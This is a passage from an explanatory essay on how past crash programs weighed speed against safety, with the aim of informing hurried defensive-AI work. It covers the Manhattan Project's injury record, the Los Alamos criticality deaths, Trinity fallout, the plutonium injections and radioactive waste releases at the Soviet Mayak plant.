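# Safety in emergency technology programs: what past crash programs kept, what they cut, and what this means for building defensive AI in a hurry

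## What a crash program is and how haste changes risk

A crash program is a large effort to produce a technology much faster than normal because the people in charge believe delay is dangerous. The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War is the standard example, and the Covid-19 vaccine effort of 2020 is probably the one that reached the most people. The word "crash" comes from the crash dive, in which a submarine's crew shortens or skips the usual steps to submerge in an emergency. By late 1940 American military engineers were using it for a batch of eighteen radar sets that Army laboratories built outside the normal purchasing rules.

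Some AI developers now work in a similar hurry. They fear dangerous AI, meaning an AI system that could cause very large harm through misuse or by acting against its developers' intentions, so they are building defensive AI, meaning any AI system built or used to prevent, detect or withstand that harm. Hardly anyone has experience building such defenses quickly, but engineers and doctors have decades of experience building reactors, rockets, vaccines and missile defenses quickly. Some of those programs injured very few people, while others poisoned whole districts. Much of the difference lies in their safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes an accident less likely or less harmful, such as a test, a limit, a barrier, a rule or an inspection.

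### How it differs from an ordinary large project

Total spending is a poor guide to whether something was a crash program. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) estimates that the US government spent about $118 billion on energy technology research between 1974 and 2008, compared with $98 billion on the Apollo moon landings and $22 billion on the atomic bomb, all in 2008 dollars. President Carter had called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", but at its peak it took 0.5 percent of federal spending, compared with 1 percent for the bomb and 2.2 percent for Apollo at their peaks. It also had several goals that sometimes conflicted, while the bomb project and Apollo had one each.

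Three marks set a crash program apart, and the most important is a deadline set by a feared event, such as an enemy's new weapon or the next wave of an epidemic. Ordinary projects have deadlines too, but a bridge that opens a year late only loses money and damages reputations. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) describe the research problems of a crisis as "urgent, high-stakes, and often unanticipated". They put urgency first because losses can run out of control if nobody contains the problem quickly. They study the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organized American civilian science for the war.

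Second, money is not the main limit. OSRD had an effectively unrestricted budget and put speed and quality ahead of cost when choosing contractors. Shortages of good scientists and materials held it back more than money did. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the bomb gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check" to build it.

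The last mark of a crash program is exemption from normal procedure. OSRD could review a proposal within a week, and its contractors almost always began work weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Most of what they skipped was paperwork. But OSRD's medical branch also paid for tests of drugs and vaccines, some of them on prisoners and people in institutions, which present rules forbid. People in a hurry can mistake a rule that protects someone for one that only causes delay, and much of the safety trouble in crash programs starts with that mistake.

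All of this comes in degrees. Apollo's deadline, the end of the 1960s, came from a promise by President Kennedy, and the feared event behind it, a lasting Soviet lead in space, had no date.

### Acting too early and acting too late

The leaders of a crash program have to weigh the risk of injuring people with a product that is not ready against the risk that the feared event will strike before people are protected.

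An ambulance driver makes the same choice on a small scale. Lights and a siren save between 42 seconds and 3.8 minutes on average, which the U.S. Fire Administration's *New Guidance on Emergency Medical Services Use of Lights and Siren* (2024) treats as clinically insignificant. They also make a crash more likely. In American records for 2016, ambulances taking a patient to hospital crashed on 17.1 of every 100,000 trips with lights and siren, and on 7.0 without. But a minute or two can decide whether a patient whose heart has stopped survives, so careful ambulance services sort their calls and use lights and siren only for the few that need them. The right amount of haste depends on how much harm waiting would do in the case at hand, and the balance between that harm and the risk of hurrying can even be written as a formula for how long to delay.

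Clean measurements of how haste affects quality are rare, because the projects people rush are often difficult ones that would have gone worse anyway. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) partly separates haste from difficulty in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and a public databank scores each result for technical quality. Researchers finished the most promising proteins (90th percentile) more than two months faster than the least promising (10th percentile), and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. This pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups with little to gain from being first, which points to racing as the cause. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments, at a cost that Hill and Stein (2025) put at $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971. The study is good evidence that racing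 makes people stop too soon, but it can't show how many accidents follow when the product is a reactor, because a flawed protein structure kills nobody and a second team can redo it.

Competitors also tend to overestimate the threat from their rivals. In a survey by Hill and Stein, 877 structural biologists guessed much too high, both about how likely a rival was to beat them and about how much that would hurt them, iSchools reports. Governments have made the same mistake with far more at stake. The United States began its bomb project out of fear of a German bomb, but according to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Germany never committed the people or resources for a real production program.

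Moving slowly also carries risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, warns that when the Pentagon fixes requirements early and then works through rigid steps, the weapon can be obsolete by the time it is delivered, sometimes decades later. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020), a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer to develop. A pandemic can kill most of its victims well before then.

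### Three ways to save time

Suppose a city learns that its old gas pipes may start leaking in the next hard winter. It wants a valve in every house that shuts off the gas when it senses a leak. Design takes 6 months, testing 12, manufacturing 8 and installation 2. The table gives the months in which each step would run under four plans.

| Plan | Design | Test | Manufacture | Install | Every house has a valve after |
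|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 1–6 | 7–18 | 19–26 | 27–28 | 28 months |
| Spending at risk | 1–6 | 7–18 | 7–14 | 19–20 | 20 months |
| Concurrency | 1–6 | 7–18 | 7–14 | 15–16 | 16 months |
| Omitting the test | 1–6 | none | 7–14 | 15–16 | 16 months |

Spending at risk means paying for later steps before earlier ones have succeeded, so the program risks money rather than safety. The city makes its valves during the test, locks them in a warehouse, and installs them only if the design passes. If the design fails, the city scraps the valves before any household has used one. Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, worked this way. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS), states that manufacturing before the trials were over raised "the financial risk, but not the product risk". According to the Congressional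 Research Service, the financial risk was that the government was paying for vaccine candidates that might never prove safe or effective.

A program can also spend at risk by paying for rival methods at once. OSRD backed a synthetic form of penicillin while other agencies and drug companies worked on growing the natural mold in bulk. The synthetic route failed during the war. Production of natural penicillin rose from 117.5 billion units in June 1944 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for roughly 650,000 patients a month. One drawback, which Gross and Sampat record, is that companies allegedly held back from building plants for natural penicillin because a synthetic version might have made the plants worthless.

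The claim that only money is at risk comes from the department that ran Warp Speed, and it is true only if the product stays in the warehouse until it passes its tests. But a city that has already paid for 50,000 valves has a motive to interpret a doubtful test result favorably.

Concurrency, which goes further, means designing, testing, manufacturing and deploying a system at the same time instead of in sequence. For weapons, GAO defines it more narrowly as overlap between developing a technology and developing the product, or between developing the product and producing it. In the example, the city gains four more months by installing valves while the test is still running. If the testers find a fault in month 17, fitters must go back to every house, and residents live with a bad valve until the fitters arrive.

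Some military examples have been expensive. The US Army bought 146 Division Air Defense guns, which went into production well before testing was complete. The program ended in 1985 after tests raised doubts about whether the gun worked at long range. In 2026 GAO reported that the Army had produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. As early as 1990, GAO called operational testing before production, meaning trials under field conditions, a "key internal control" against buying things that do not work.

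The statistical case against concurrency is weaker than the anecdotes suggest. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, measured concurrency in 14 weapons programs as the share of initial operational testing planned for after the decision to produce. Differences in concurrency accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth and only a couple of percent of the variation in delay. The Patriot missile, with 83 percent of this testing still to come, took 24 percent longer than planned, while the CH-53 helicopter, with none, took 139 percent longer. The sample is small, and the study measured only cost and delay, so it doesn't show whether concurrency injures people.

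Omitting a step is the simplest way to save time. If the city drops the test, it has its valves in place after 16 months, no sooner than under concurrency, and it loses the information the test would have provided. If the design is sound, the city has saved the cost of the test, and skipping it looks like a good decision. If the design is faulty, a household is the first to find out, whereas under concurrency the testers would have a good chance of finding the fault by month 18.

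People can also in effect skip a safety check without quite noticing, if they still carry it out but have come to regard its findings as minor. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen intermittent, poorly understood problems at the joints of its booster rockets. In *The Next Accident*, an essay for NASA, the space historian Chaikin argues that mounting schedule pressure skewed how decision makers perceived those problems.

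### The safeguards that haste can remove

Some safeguards are part of the product or the workplace. A safety margin is strength or capacity beyond what engineers calculate is necessary, kept in case they are wrong. The city's valve might withstand four times the pressure in the street main. A physical barrier stands between people and the hazard, like a steel housing around the valve or thick concrete around a reactor. An exposure limit caps how much of a hazard one person may receive in a given time. The usual example is a limit on radiation dose, but a cap on how much gas the fitters inhale during a shift would also be an exposure limit.

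Other safeguards control when the product reaches people, and how many. A pre-use test tries the product out before anyone depends on it. Staged release means giving it to a small group first, such as one street, and expanding to a district and then the city only if no serious problem appears. Vaccine trials expand the same way. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) gives the usual sizes as fewer than 100 volunteers in the first phase, a few dozen to hundreds in the second, and several hundred to thousands in the third.

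Monitoring after release is a systematic search for harm once a product is in use, and even products tested without haste need it. For example, *How safe are new drugs* followed 528 new substances approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, of which 22 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons.

The rest concern who decides and who pays. Independent oversight is review by people who do not answer to those responsible for the schedule. Stop authority is the power, held by a named person or body, to halt work on safety grounds. The two are often separate, since an independent reviewer may have no power beyond writing a memo. A trial of epoetin, an anemia drug, in breast cancer patients had both. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* describes how an independent safety committee spotted a danger signal and ended the trial.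 The harm, which included deaths, was reported 13 years after the drug's approval.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that a product causes, and it gives manufacturers an incentive to look for faults before they are sued. Governments in a hurry have sometimes taken on this duty themselves to persuade companies to take part, which weakens that incentive.

### Reading an accident record

We can compare crash programs by asking five questions about each. What did its leaders fear, and how good was their evidence? Which safeguards did they keep? Which did they cut or weaken? How many people were exposed to danger, and how many of them were hurt in accidents? Who, if anyone, could stop the work? The famous programs, however, are a biased sample.

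The question about accidents is the hardest to answer accurately. A raw count misleads without a denominator, such as the number of people, doses, launches or working hours. American ambulance crews use lights and siren on about 74 percent of their runs to a call, so most crashes on those runs would involve a siren even if sirens were harmless. Finding out whether sirens add risk requires comparing crash rates per 100,000 runs with and without them. Similarly, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a count that sounds alarming, but it also reports that fewer than 2 percent of the drugs approved in the United States between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn.

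A small number of trials can also make a program look safer than it is. If each rocket launch had a one-in-ten chance of a fatal accident, ten launches would still pass without one about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Crash programs often fly few rockets and run few reactors, so a clean record may reflect good safeguards or luck.

A program's own accident count also misses delayed harm, which is injury that appears long after exposure. A program can record deaths from a rocket explosion because they happen at once, but radiation can cause cancer decades later, when the program has closed and the worker has moved away. A fair comparison between a rocket program and a plutonium plant therefore has to add follow-up studies of the plant's workers and neighbors to the plant's own figures. Where nobody carried out such studies, the plant's count is only a minimum.

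## The American atomic bomb project, 1942–1946

Between January 1943 and June 1945, the people building the American atomic bomb worked about 548 million hours and suffered 3,879 disabling injuries, 62 of them fatal. A disabling injury was one that killed a worker, caused a permanent disability or kept someone off work the next day. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project from August 1942, reported these figures in the safety volume of its own history. It also reported injury rates 62 percent below those of comparable private industry.

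That percentage appears to be an average of three results. The District had 60 percent fewer deaths, 70 percent fewer disabling injuries and 57 percent fewer lost workdays than expected from national rates. Its advantage over other Army work was smaller, as its 1944 rates show.

| Work done in 1944 | Disabling injuries per million hours | Deaths per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| District construction | 6.50 | 0.14 |
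| Other new Army construction | 10.51 | 0.33 |
| Private construction | 27.70 | 0.44 |
| District plants and laboratories | 8.09 | 0.03 |
| Army Ordnance plants | 6.50 | 0.06 |
| Private manufacturing | 18.40 | 0.08 |

The safety record in construction, where 54 of the 62 deaths occurred, still looks good. The plants and laboratories had more injuries per hour worked than the Ordnance plants, which made conventional weapons. Their death rate was low, but it is based on three deaths, too few to prove much.

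The District's own safety staff, who had an obvious interest in reporting a good record, compiled these numbers and called the result "an impressive one". The insurance accounts support their judgment, since contractors paid half the standard premium for workers' compensation and still received sizeable refunds.

The count excludes Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, because General Leslie Groves, who commanded the whole project, supervised it directly from Washington. The count also excludes firms that sold the District goods at a fixed price. The Army recorded 24 fatal accidents at Los Alamos between early 1943 and September 1946, and *How to die at Los Alamos* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes each one. The dead included a laborer in an unshored eight-foot ditch, a ten-year-old whose canoe capsized, and three janitors who drank wine mixed with antifreeze. Four were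 scientists, two of whom were killed by radiation. The 24 can't simply be added to the 62 because they cover a longer period and include deaths off the job.

Delayed harm is missing too. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) reviews later studies of workers at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Among 106,020 people who worked there between 1943 and 1985, deaths from all causes and from all cancers were close to national rates, but white men had 18 percent more lung cancer deaths than expected. Another study followed 14,095 workers at one Oak Ridge laboratory. Each additional 10 millisieverts of radiation (roughly the dose from one body scan) received after age 45 was associated with 4 to 7 percent more cancer deaths, depending on the delay researchers assumed between exposure and death. Both studies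 mix wartime workers with people hired decades later, so neither gives a toll for the bomb project. Many wartime records no longer exist and the rest are scattered among archives, so a reliable toll may never be possible.

### A dollar a month for safety

The safety program cost about $2.8 million up to June 1945, or roughly a dollar per employee per month. The District's own safety staff peaked at 72, including clerks and driving examiners. Every main contractor with a thousand or more workers also had to hire a full-time safety engineer.

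Most of the safety staff's work was ordinary industrial practice applied to unusually rushed construction. Men sometimes worked on four levels of a structure at once, so contractors enforced hard-hat rules, closed floor openings and scheduled dangerous jobs for times when nobody was underneath. After records showed 91 accidents among carpenters at Oak Ridge, the safety staff traced four out of five at least partly to supervisors and set up training for the foremen.

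At the plant that separated uranium with electromagnets, five safeguards protected anyone who had to enter a high-voltage enclosure. The worker telephoned the control room to have the current turned off, then locked a switch in the off position and removed its key, which also opened the door. If the current was still on, opening the door cut it automatically. A grounding hook drained the charge from the metal parts before the worker stepped inside.

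Some of these measures also saved time. One crew had been vacuuming dust from high beams without safety lines. Once the men had belts and lines, they moved so much faster that, according to their employer, half as many could do the job.

The safety engineers could only advise. The officers in charge of construction or operations had full responsibility for safety and also answered for the schedule. The project therefore had no independent oversight of this work, and the people who could stop it had the strongest reasons not to. The Manhattan District never used its contractual powers to enforce a safety rule, or even threatened to, which it credited to the contractors' splendid cooperation. The falling injury rates suggest that the cooperation was real, but nobody found out whether a safety engineer's objection could have delayed a plant.

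### What secrecy removed

State labor departments and the insurance companies that paid for injuries normally inspected factories. In most cases the District turned both away to keep secret what it was making. It assured them that conditions were safe and did the inspections itself. Its inspectors toured the smaller sites, while resident engineers at the larger ones reported hazards once or twice a month. After a fatal accident the District appointed a board of officers, engineers and safety specialists to investigate. The National Safety Council, a private organization, did send surveyors to Oak Ridge and to Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, but they advised on traffic, homes and schools.

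The District's own inspections seem to have been an adequate substitute for state inspections in preventing falls and electric shocks. The District could copy published safety codes, and its inspectors could spot a missing handrail as well as state inspectors could. Protecting workers from new materials was harder. In the medical volume of its history, the Manhattan District (1947) admits that laboratories and even some plants were already using many of the materials that its doctors still had to study. Security rules also limited what related projects could tell each other, so some teams repeated others' work. The University of Chicago ran some of its most important operations in a building that had been a brewery and then a stable.

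Secrecy also affected what officials were willing to tell workers. In a comment on Wellerstein's essay, the writer Emily Strasser quotes a project memo of 26 July 1945 about workers exposed to occupational disease. The memo describes rotation as vital to the workers' health but expected to arouse suspicion. It also expresses a fear that people who learned of permanent damage would lose their "spirit and willingness" to work.

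### The extra fuel channels at Hanford

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors and added a safety margin that turned out to be essential. Each reactor was a graphite block with horizontal tubes that held uranium fuel and cooling water. Physicists in Chicago had calculated that about 1,500 tubes would be enough. DuPont's engineers knew from chemical plants that new processes rarely behave as calculated, so they added tubes in the corners of the block, for a total of 2,004, though some of the physicists thought this was a waste of time.

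DuPont began loading fuel into the first reactor on 13 September 1944, and the chain reaction started late on 26 September. The operators raised the power to 9 megawatts, out of a planned 250. After a few hours the power began to fall, although nobody had changed anything, and by the next evening the reactor had stopped. Several hours later it ran again, then faded in the same way.

The physicists John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi worked out the cause from the timing. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, half of which turns into xenon-135 in under seven hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons thousands of times more readily than the uranium fuel does. A reactor needs those neutrons to keep splitting uranium, so the reaction stopped as xenon built up. Half of the xenon-135 decays in about nine hours, which is why the reactor recovered after a while.

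The solution was to put fuel in the extra tubes. With more uranium in the block, the reactor produced more neutrons and a smaller share escaped at the edges, so enough remained to sustain the chain reaction even after the xenon absorbed some. The reactor reached full operation in February 1945. With only 1,500 tubes, it could have run only at low power, and DuPont might have had to rebuild it.

Nobody had added the tubes with xenon in mind. Because a reactor shutting down in this way injures no one, the tubes mainly protected the schedule.

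### Critical mass and the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin

Physicists at Los Alamos worked with almost no safety margin. To find out how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, they assembled nearly that much on a table.

When a neutron splits a nucleus of plutonium or uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. In a small lump, most of them escape through the surface and the reaction stops. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the amount at which each fission leads, on average, to one more. Surrounding the lump with a reflector, a material that bounces neutrons back, lowers the critical mass. For pure uranium-235 it is about 46 kilograms bare but only about 15 inside a thick layer of tungsten carbide, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 235U and 239Pu Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a technical history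 from the laboratory.

Suppose each neutron produces, on average, k neutrons in the next generation. Below the critical point, k is less than 1, and one neutron from outside leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The experimenters added material piece by piece, measured this multiplication with counters and plotted its inverse, which falls to zero at the critical mass.

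Just above the critical point, the reaction still grows slowly because well under 1 percent of the neutrons are released after a delay. If k exceeds 1 by more than that fraction, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons. It can then grow enormously in less than a thousandth of a second, too fast for anyone to pull a piece away. Adding one brick of reflector can be enough to raise k past this threshold, and a human hand also reflects neutrons.

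The laboratory had two warnings before anyone died. The Dragon experiment dropped a piece of uranium through a nearly critical stack to create a short burst of fission. On 11 February 1945 the burst was much larger than intended, and the uranium blistered and swelled. On 6 June water leaked into a plastic box holding 35 kilograms of enriched uranium and set off a chain reaction. People nearby received nonlethal doses of radiation, and the laboratory used the same uranium again three days later.

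Late at night on 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere, alone except for a guard 12 feet away. His counters indicated that one more brick would probably take the pile past critical, and as he drew the brick back, it slipped and fell onto the pile. He pushed it off at once but had already received a fatal dose, and he died on 15 September. The laboratory then forbade anyone to do hazardous experiments alone, but still allowed people to do them by hand.

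Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin used the same sphere to show a colleague, Alvin Graves, how to do such an experiment. The demonstration was unplanned. According to the physicist Raemer Schreiber, who was working in the same room, Slotin said he would do it "in about two minutes". Slotin lowered a hollow half-shell of beryllium over the plutonium and held up one edge with a screwdriver. When the shell slipped, Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat, and Slotin flipped the shell away. Slotin died nine days later. Seven other people received smaller doses of radiation.

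The laboratory kept its emergency habits after the war, and both fatal accidents happened then. Japan agreed to surrender in mid-August 1945, about a week before Daghlian's accident. *Criticality Experiments* points out that thousands of soldiers were dying every day in 1945, which is a fair defense of the work in February and June but not of the two experiments that killed people.

Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, blames the laboratory's managers for failing to introduce effective controls after the earlier accidents. He also reprints the report that Schreiber wrote a week after Slotin's accident. Schreiber denied that Slotin had been criminally negligent. Counters were running, Slotin had provided wedges to catch the shell (they failed), and none of the experienced people in the room had objected. Since everyone had nominally followed the rules, Schreiber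 doubted that more rules would be enough. He wanted several responsible people to see each plan in advance, with any of them able to veto it, and observers whose job was to stop anything that looked dangerous. He also favored remote control, but only with a fast automatic shutdown. He warned that if this experiment had been run remotely without one, it might have become a real explosion, because Slotin would not have been there to stop the reaction himself.

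The deputy director suspended all hand assembly until the laboratory had a remote-control building. Under the new rules, operators could be in the room only if it would take several independent, improbable failures together to make the material go critical. Each assembly needed two separate shutdown devices and written procedures. The safeguards worked, and the laboratory could have adopted them before the second death. The only fatal experimental accident of this kind in the United States since then killed three people at the SL-1 reactor in 1961.

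### Fallout from the Trinity test

Unlike Daghlian and Slotin, who knew what they were handling, the ranchers living near the Trinity site in New Mexico knew nothing about the first nuclear explosion until it woke them at about 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945.

Planners had long treated fallout, the radioactive dust that drops from the cloud, as a minor problem. A rehearsal on 7 May hinted that it was more serious. The team blew up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive with some dissolved reactor fuel inside. They expected 10 percent of the radioactivity to stay in and around the crater, but only 2 percent did, because the updraft carried so much away. In June two Los Alamos scientists warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force an evacuation, according to the National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified documents. Serious planning for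 monitoring and evacuation began only then, a few weeks before the test.

Fear of a German bomb had started the hurry, and Germany had surrendered in May. The test date still left little room for caution, because Groves wanted a result in time for the Allied conference at Potsdam, due to begin on 16 July. The project's meteorologist preferred a date between 18 and 21 July. He expected thunderstorms on the 16th but agreed that the test could go ahead, and rain delayed it by an hour and a half.

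The CDC, the federal health agency, later reconstructed the safety arrangements for the Trinity test from Los Alamos archives. Army agents mapped everyone living within 40 miles, and 160 soldiers stood by with vehicles to evacuate people. Groves ruled out any advance warning, partly to keep the test secret. He also worried about lawsuits. Two days before the test, the project's doctors set the limit for a member of the public at 75 roentgens (a measure of gamma-ray exposure) over two weeks, with a peak of 15 an hour. The normal limit for Los Alamos workers was 0.1 roentgens a day, or 1.4 over two weeks. The doctors were trying to prevent radiation sickness and had given little thought to cancer decades later.

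The bomb was about twice as powerful as the upper end of the forecast. The cloud drifted northeast, not northwest as monitors had first expected. By 8:49 a.m. they had measured 6.5 roentgens an hour beside a highway, and the chief monitor sent word that people in the area might receive 90 percent of the limit. In a gorge that the monitors named Hot Canyon, the reading was about 20 roentgens an hour, above the agreed peak. The readings fell as the dust settled, and at 1 p.m. the Army dismissed the evacuation troops without moving anyone.

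The project protected its own people more quickly. Soon after the explosion, instruments at one observation shelter showed rising radiation, and everyone there left so fast that some cars arrived at camp running on their wheel hubs. Two hours later, the level around the shelter was 0.01 to 0.02 roentgens an hour, roughly a thousandth of the reading in Hot Canyon.

The next day two doctors found a house about a mile from the worst readings. The Ratliffs, an elderly couple, lived there with their young grandson, and the Army's survey had missed them. The doctors estimated that the family would receive 47 roentgens over two weeks, which was under the evacuation limit but more than 30 times what a laboratory worker was allowed to receive in the same period. That figure covers only radiation from outside the body. The Ratliffs drank rainwater from their roof, and it rained the night after the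 test, so they probably swallowed fallout as well, though nobody measured how much.

Over the next two years, project staff visited the ranch at least seven times, on a pretext, to see whether the family looked ill. They never told the family the real reason, even after the bomb was public knowledge. Louis Hempelmann, who led the medical group at the test, said in 1986 that a few people had probably received too much radiation but that neither side could prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it".

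CDC found the surviving data too thin to determine how much the Trinity test had harmed people. The National Cancer Institute has since estimated the radiation doses and the number of cancers they were likely to cause. According to the National Security Archive's summary, fallout could account for 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, but only 0.3 percent of all their cancers. Five counties would have more than 70 percent of the extra cases. These estimates come from models based on sparse measurements, so the true numbers may be quite different. The 1990 law that compensates people downwind of nuclear tests did not cover those in New Mexico for more than three decades.

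Within days of the Trinity test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the site was too small and that any future test needed a site with no people within 150 miles, according to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, an Energy Department account. The nearest ranches at Trinity had been less than 20 miles away.

### Plutonium injections

The project did take radiation seriously for its own workers. It set exposure limits, issued film badges and tested blood and urine. Plutonium was harder to monitor because it lodges in bone, where doctors could not measure it in a living person. They could measure it in urine, but to estimate the total in the body from that, they needed to know how fast people excrete it.

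The project's doctors began injecting plutonium into hospital patients in April 1945. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who was in the hospital after a car accident. By July 1947 doctors in Rochester, Chicago and California had injected 17 more. With one possible exception, the patients did not know that they were part of an experiment that could not help them.

ACHRE, a 1990s presidential committee on American radiation experiments, traced the planning of the plutonium injections through the project's letters and reports. The Rochester team preferred patients who would benefit from a month or more in the hospital, and it avoided people with cancer because their bodies might handle plutonium differently. Two of the Rochester patients lived until 1975 and 1984, so not all the subjects were close to death. In California the subjects included a boy with bone cancer whose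 parents had brought him from Australia for treatment in 1946.

The experiment also had a scientific weakness. Workers were most likely to inhale plutonium, but the researchers injected it and had to assume that the body treats both the same way. Later work showed that inhaled and injected plutonium can settle differently in the body.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, kept the work secret. It refused to declassify reports that year, and in 1950 it approved the main report only as a confidential document. The District's accident statistics could not have included these people, because the doctors had exposed them on purpose.

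### Whom the safeguards protected

The project was good at preventing injuries from falls, moving machinery, electricity and traffic. These hazards threatened workers it could not easily replace, and an injury left a job unfilled the next morning. Safety and speed mostly required the same things, which may be why safety advice was enough without the authority to enforce it. Even the crude radiation limits for plant workers kept doses far below those of Soviet plutonium workers a few years later.

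The project did much worse at protecting people when doing so would have compromised secrecy or caused delay, and when the harm would appear late, if at all. Those hazards fell on ranchers and hospital patients, who had no part in the work and did not know they were in danger. Nobody outside the project could object on their behalf, because it had shut out or misled everyone who might have. The physicists at Los Alamos, by contrast, were the most valued people in the program and understood the danger better than anyone, but their colleagues trusted them so completely that no one in the room told Slotin to stop.

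## Soviet and British plutonium plants, 1946–1957

The Soviet Union and Britain both began building plutonium plants soon after the Second World War. Soviet leaders wanted to end the American monopoly on the bomb. British ministers had expected to keep sharing nuclear research with the United States, but Congress ended the exchange in 1946, and the ministers feared facing an enemy alone. Both plants had a major accident in the autumn of 1957, eleven days apart.

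### Worker doses at Mayak

The Soviet plant, Mayak, stood in the southern Urals. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) describes it as apparently modeled on Hanford and notes reports that some 70,000 labor camp prisoners built it. The first reactor started in June 1948. By August 1949 the site had turned its first plutonium into metal for weapons.

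Workers wore film badges, so researchers know a good deal about their exposure to radiation from outside the body. The first two figures in the table come from *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008). The others come from *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* (Azizova, Bannikova and colleagues, 2018), a cohort study of 22,377 people hired at the main plants between 1948 and 1982. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv).

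| Workers and period | Average external dose, mSv a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor plant, 1949 | 936 |
| Chemical plant, 1949–1953 | more than 700 |
| All main plants, 1951 | 300 |
| All main plants, 1960 | 50 |
| All main plants, after 1980 | 8 |

The two sets of figures differ, probably mostly because the later study averages over all the plants and uses reconstructed doses. The early doses were very high in both sets. According to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, Mayak workers received a larger average total dose than Japanese atomic bomb survivors, though over years rather than in an instant.

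A committee drew up the first Soviet radiation standards in 1946, and Mayak adopted general rules in 1948. Accounts of the plant's early dose limit range from about 300 to 600 mSv a year, and average doses at the reactor and chemical plants exceeded even the higher figure. A Los Alamos worker exposed at the daily limit there would have received about 300 mSv in a year, so the written American and Soviet rules may have been very similar, but Mayak's managers kept people working after they had passed the limit.

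In January 1949, operators had to empty the first Soviet plutonium production reactor because its aluminum tubes had corroded and were leaking. The normal method, dropping the fuel out of the bottom, would have ruined much of it, and the country had too little uranium for a second load. So workers pulled tens of thousands of radioactive fuel pieces out through the top, largely by hand, and saved the undamaged ones for reuse. The reactor was running again in about two months.

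Many workers also inhaled plutonium. They took in the most between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation*. The historian Kate Brown writes that managers skimped on training, facilities and radiation monitoring, and that security officials kept workers ignorant of what they were handling.

Studies of these workers have found raised rates of leukemia and of lung, liver and bone cancer. Azizova and colleagues found that workers with a total dose above 2,000 mSv developed non-melanoma skin cancer at two and a half times the rate of those below 50 mSv. Their analysis left out 43 workers who had suffered acute radiation sickness.

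### Waste in the Techa River

To extract plutonium, a plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid, which leaves a large volume of radioactive liquid. Mayak planned to keep the most radioactive part in tanks and release the rest into open water. But its chemical plant began operating in early 1949, and the main storage tanks apparently did not come into use until 1953. For most of the time in between, the plant released waste it had nowhere else to put into the river and then a lake.

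Between 1949 and 1956, Mayak discharged 76 million cubic meters of waste into the Techa River, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. The waste contained about 100,000 terabecquerels (TBq, each a trillion atomic decays per second) of radioactivity, about 95 percent of which entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951. Some releases were unplanned, and Russian specialists later called these "wild discharges".

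About 28,000 people lived in villages along the river, and for many it was the main source of drinking water. Nobody warned them. In the summer of 1951, the plant surveyed the river and measured 5 roentgens an hour on parts of the bank at Metlino, a village of 1,200 people 7 kilometers downstream. Anyone standing there would have received a Los Alamos worker's two-week allowance in under 20 minutes. The average dose among Metlino's villagers eventually reached an estimated 1,400 mSv.

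That September the plant began sending the waste to Lake Karachay, which had no outlet. In 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, wind blew radioactive dust from the lake's exposed bed over an area where 41,500 people lived. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away from the Techa between 1953 and 1961, but Standring and colleagues point out that the villagers had already received most of their dose by then.

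An early study of 28,100 exposed people found 37 cases of leukemia, where researchers expected 14 to 23, but no convincing increase in other cancers. After longer follow-up, preliminary results show an excess of both leukemia and solid cancers, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2020), which helps fund the research.

### The tank explosion of September 1957

The radioactive waste generated heat, so it was stored in steel tanks surrounded by cooling water in a buried concrete vault. Cochran and colleagues describe how one tank came to explode. Some of the monitoring instruments failed, and radiation in the vault was too strong for anyone to repair them. As liquid evaporated, the tanks floated upward and broke the seals on their pipes, and waste leaked into the cooling water. The contaminated water had to be treated in the same part of the plant that processed the waste, which could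 not handle both, so the operators began cooling the tanks only part of the time. Slowing plutonium production until they had more treatment capacity would have been safer, but they kept the plant running.

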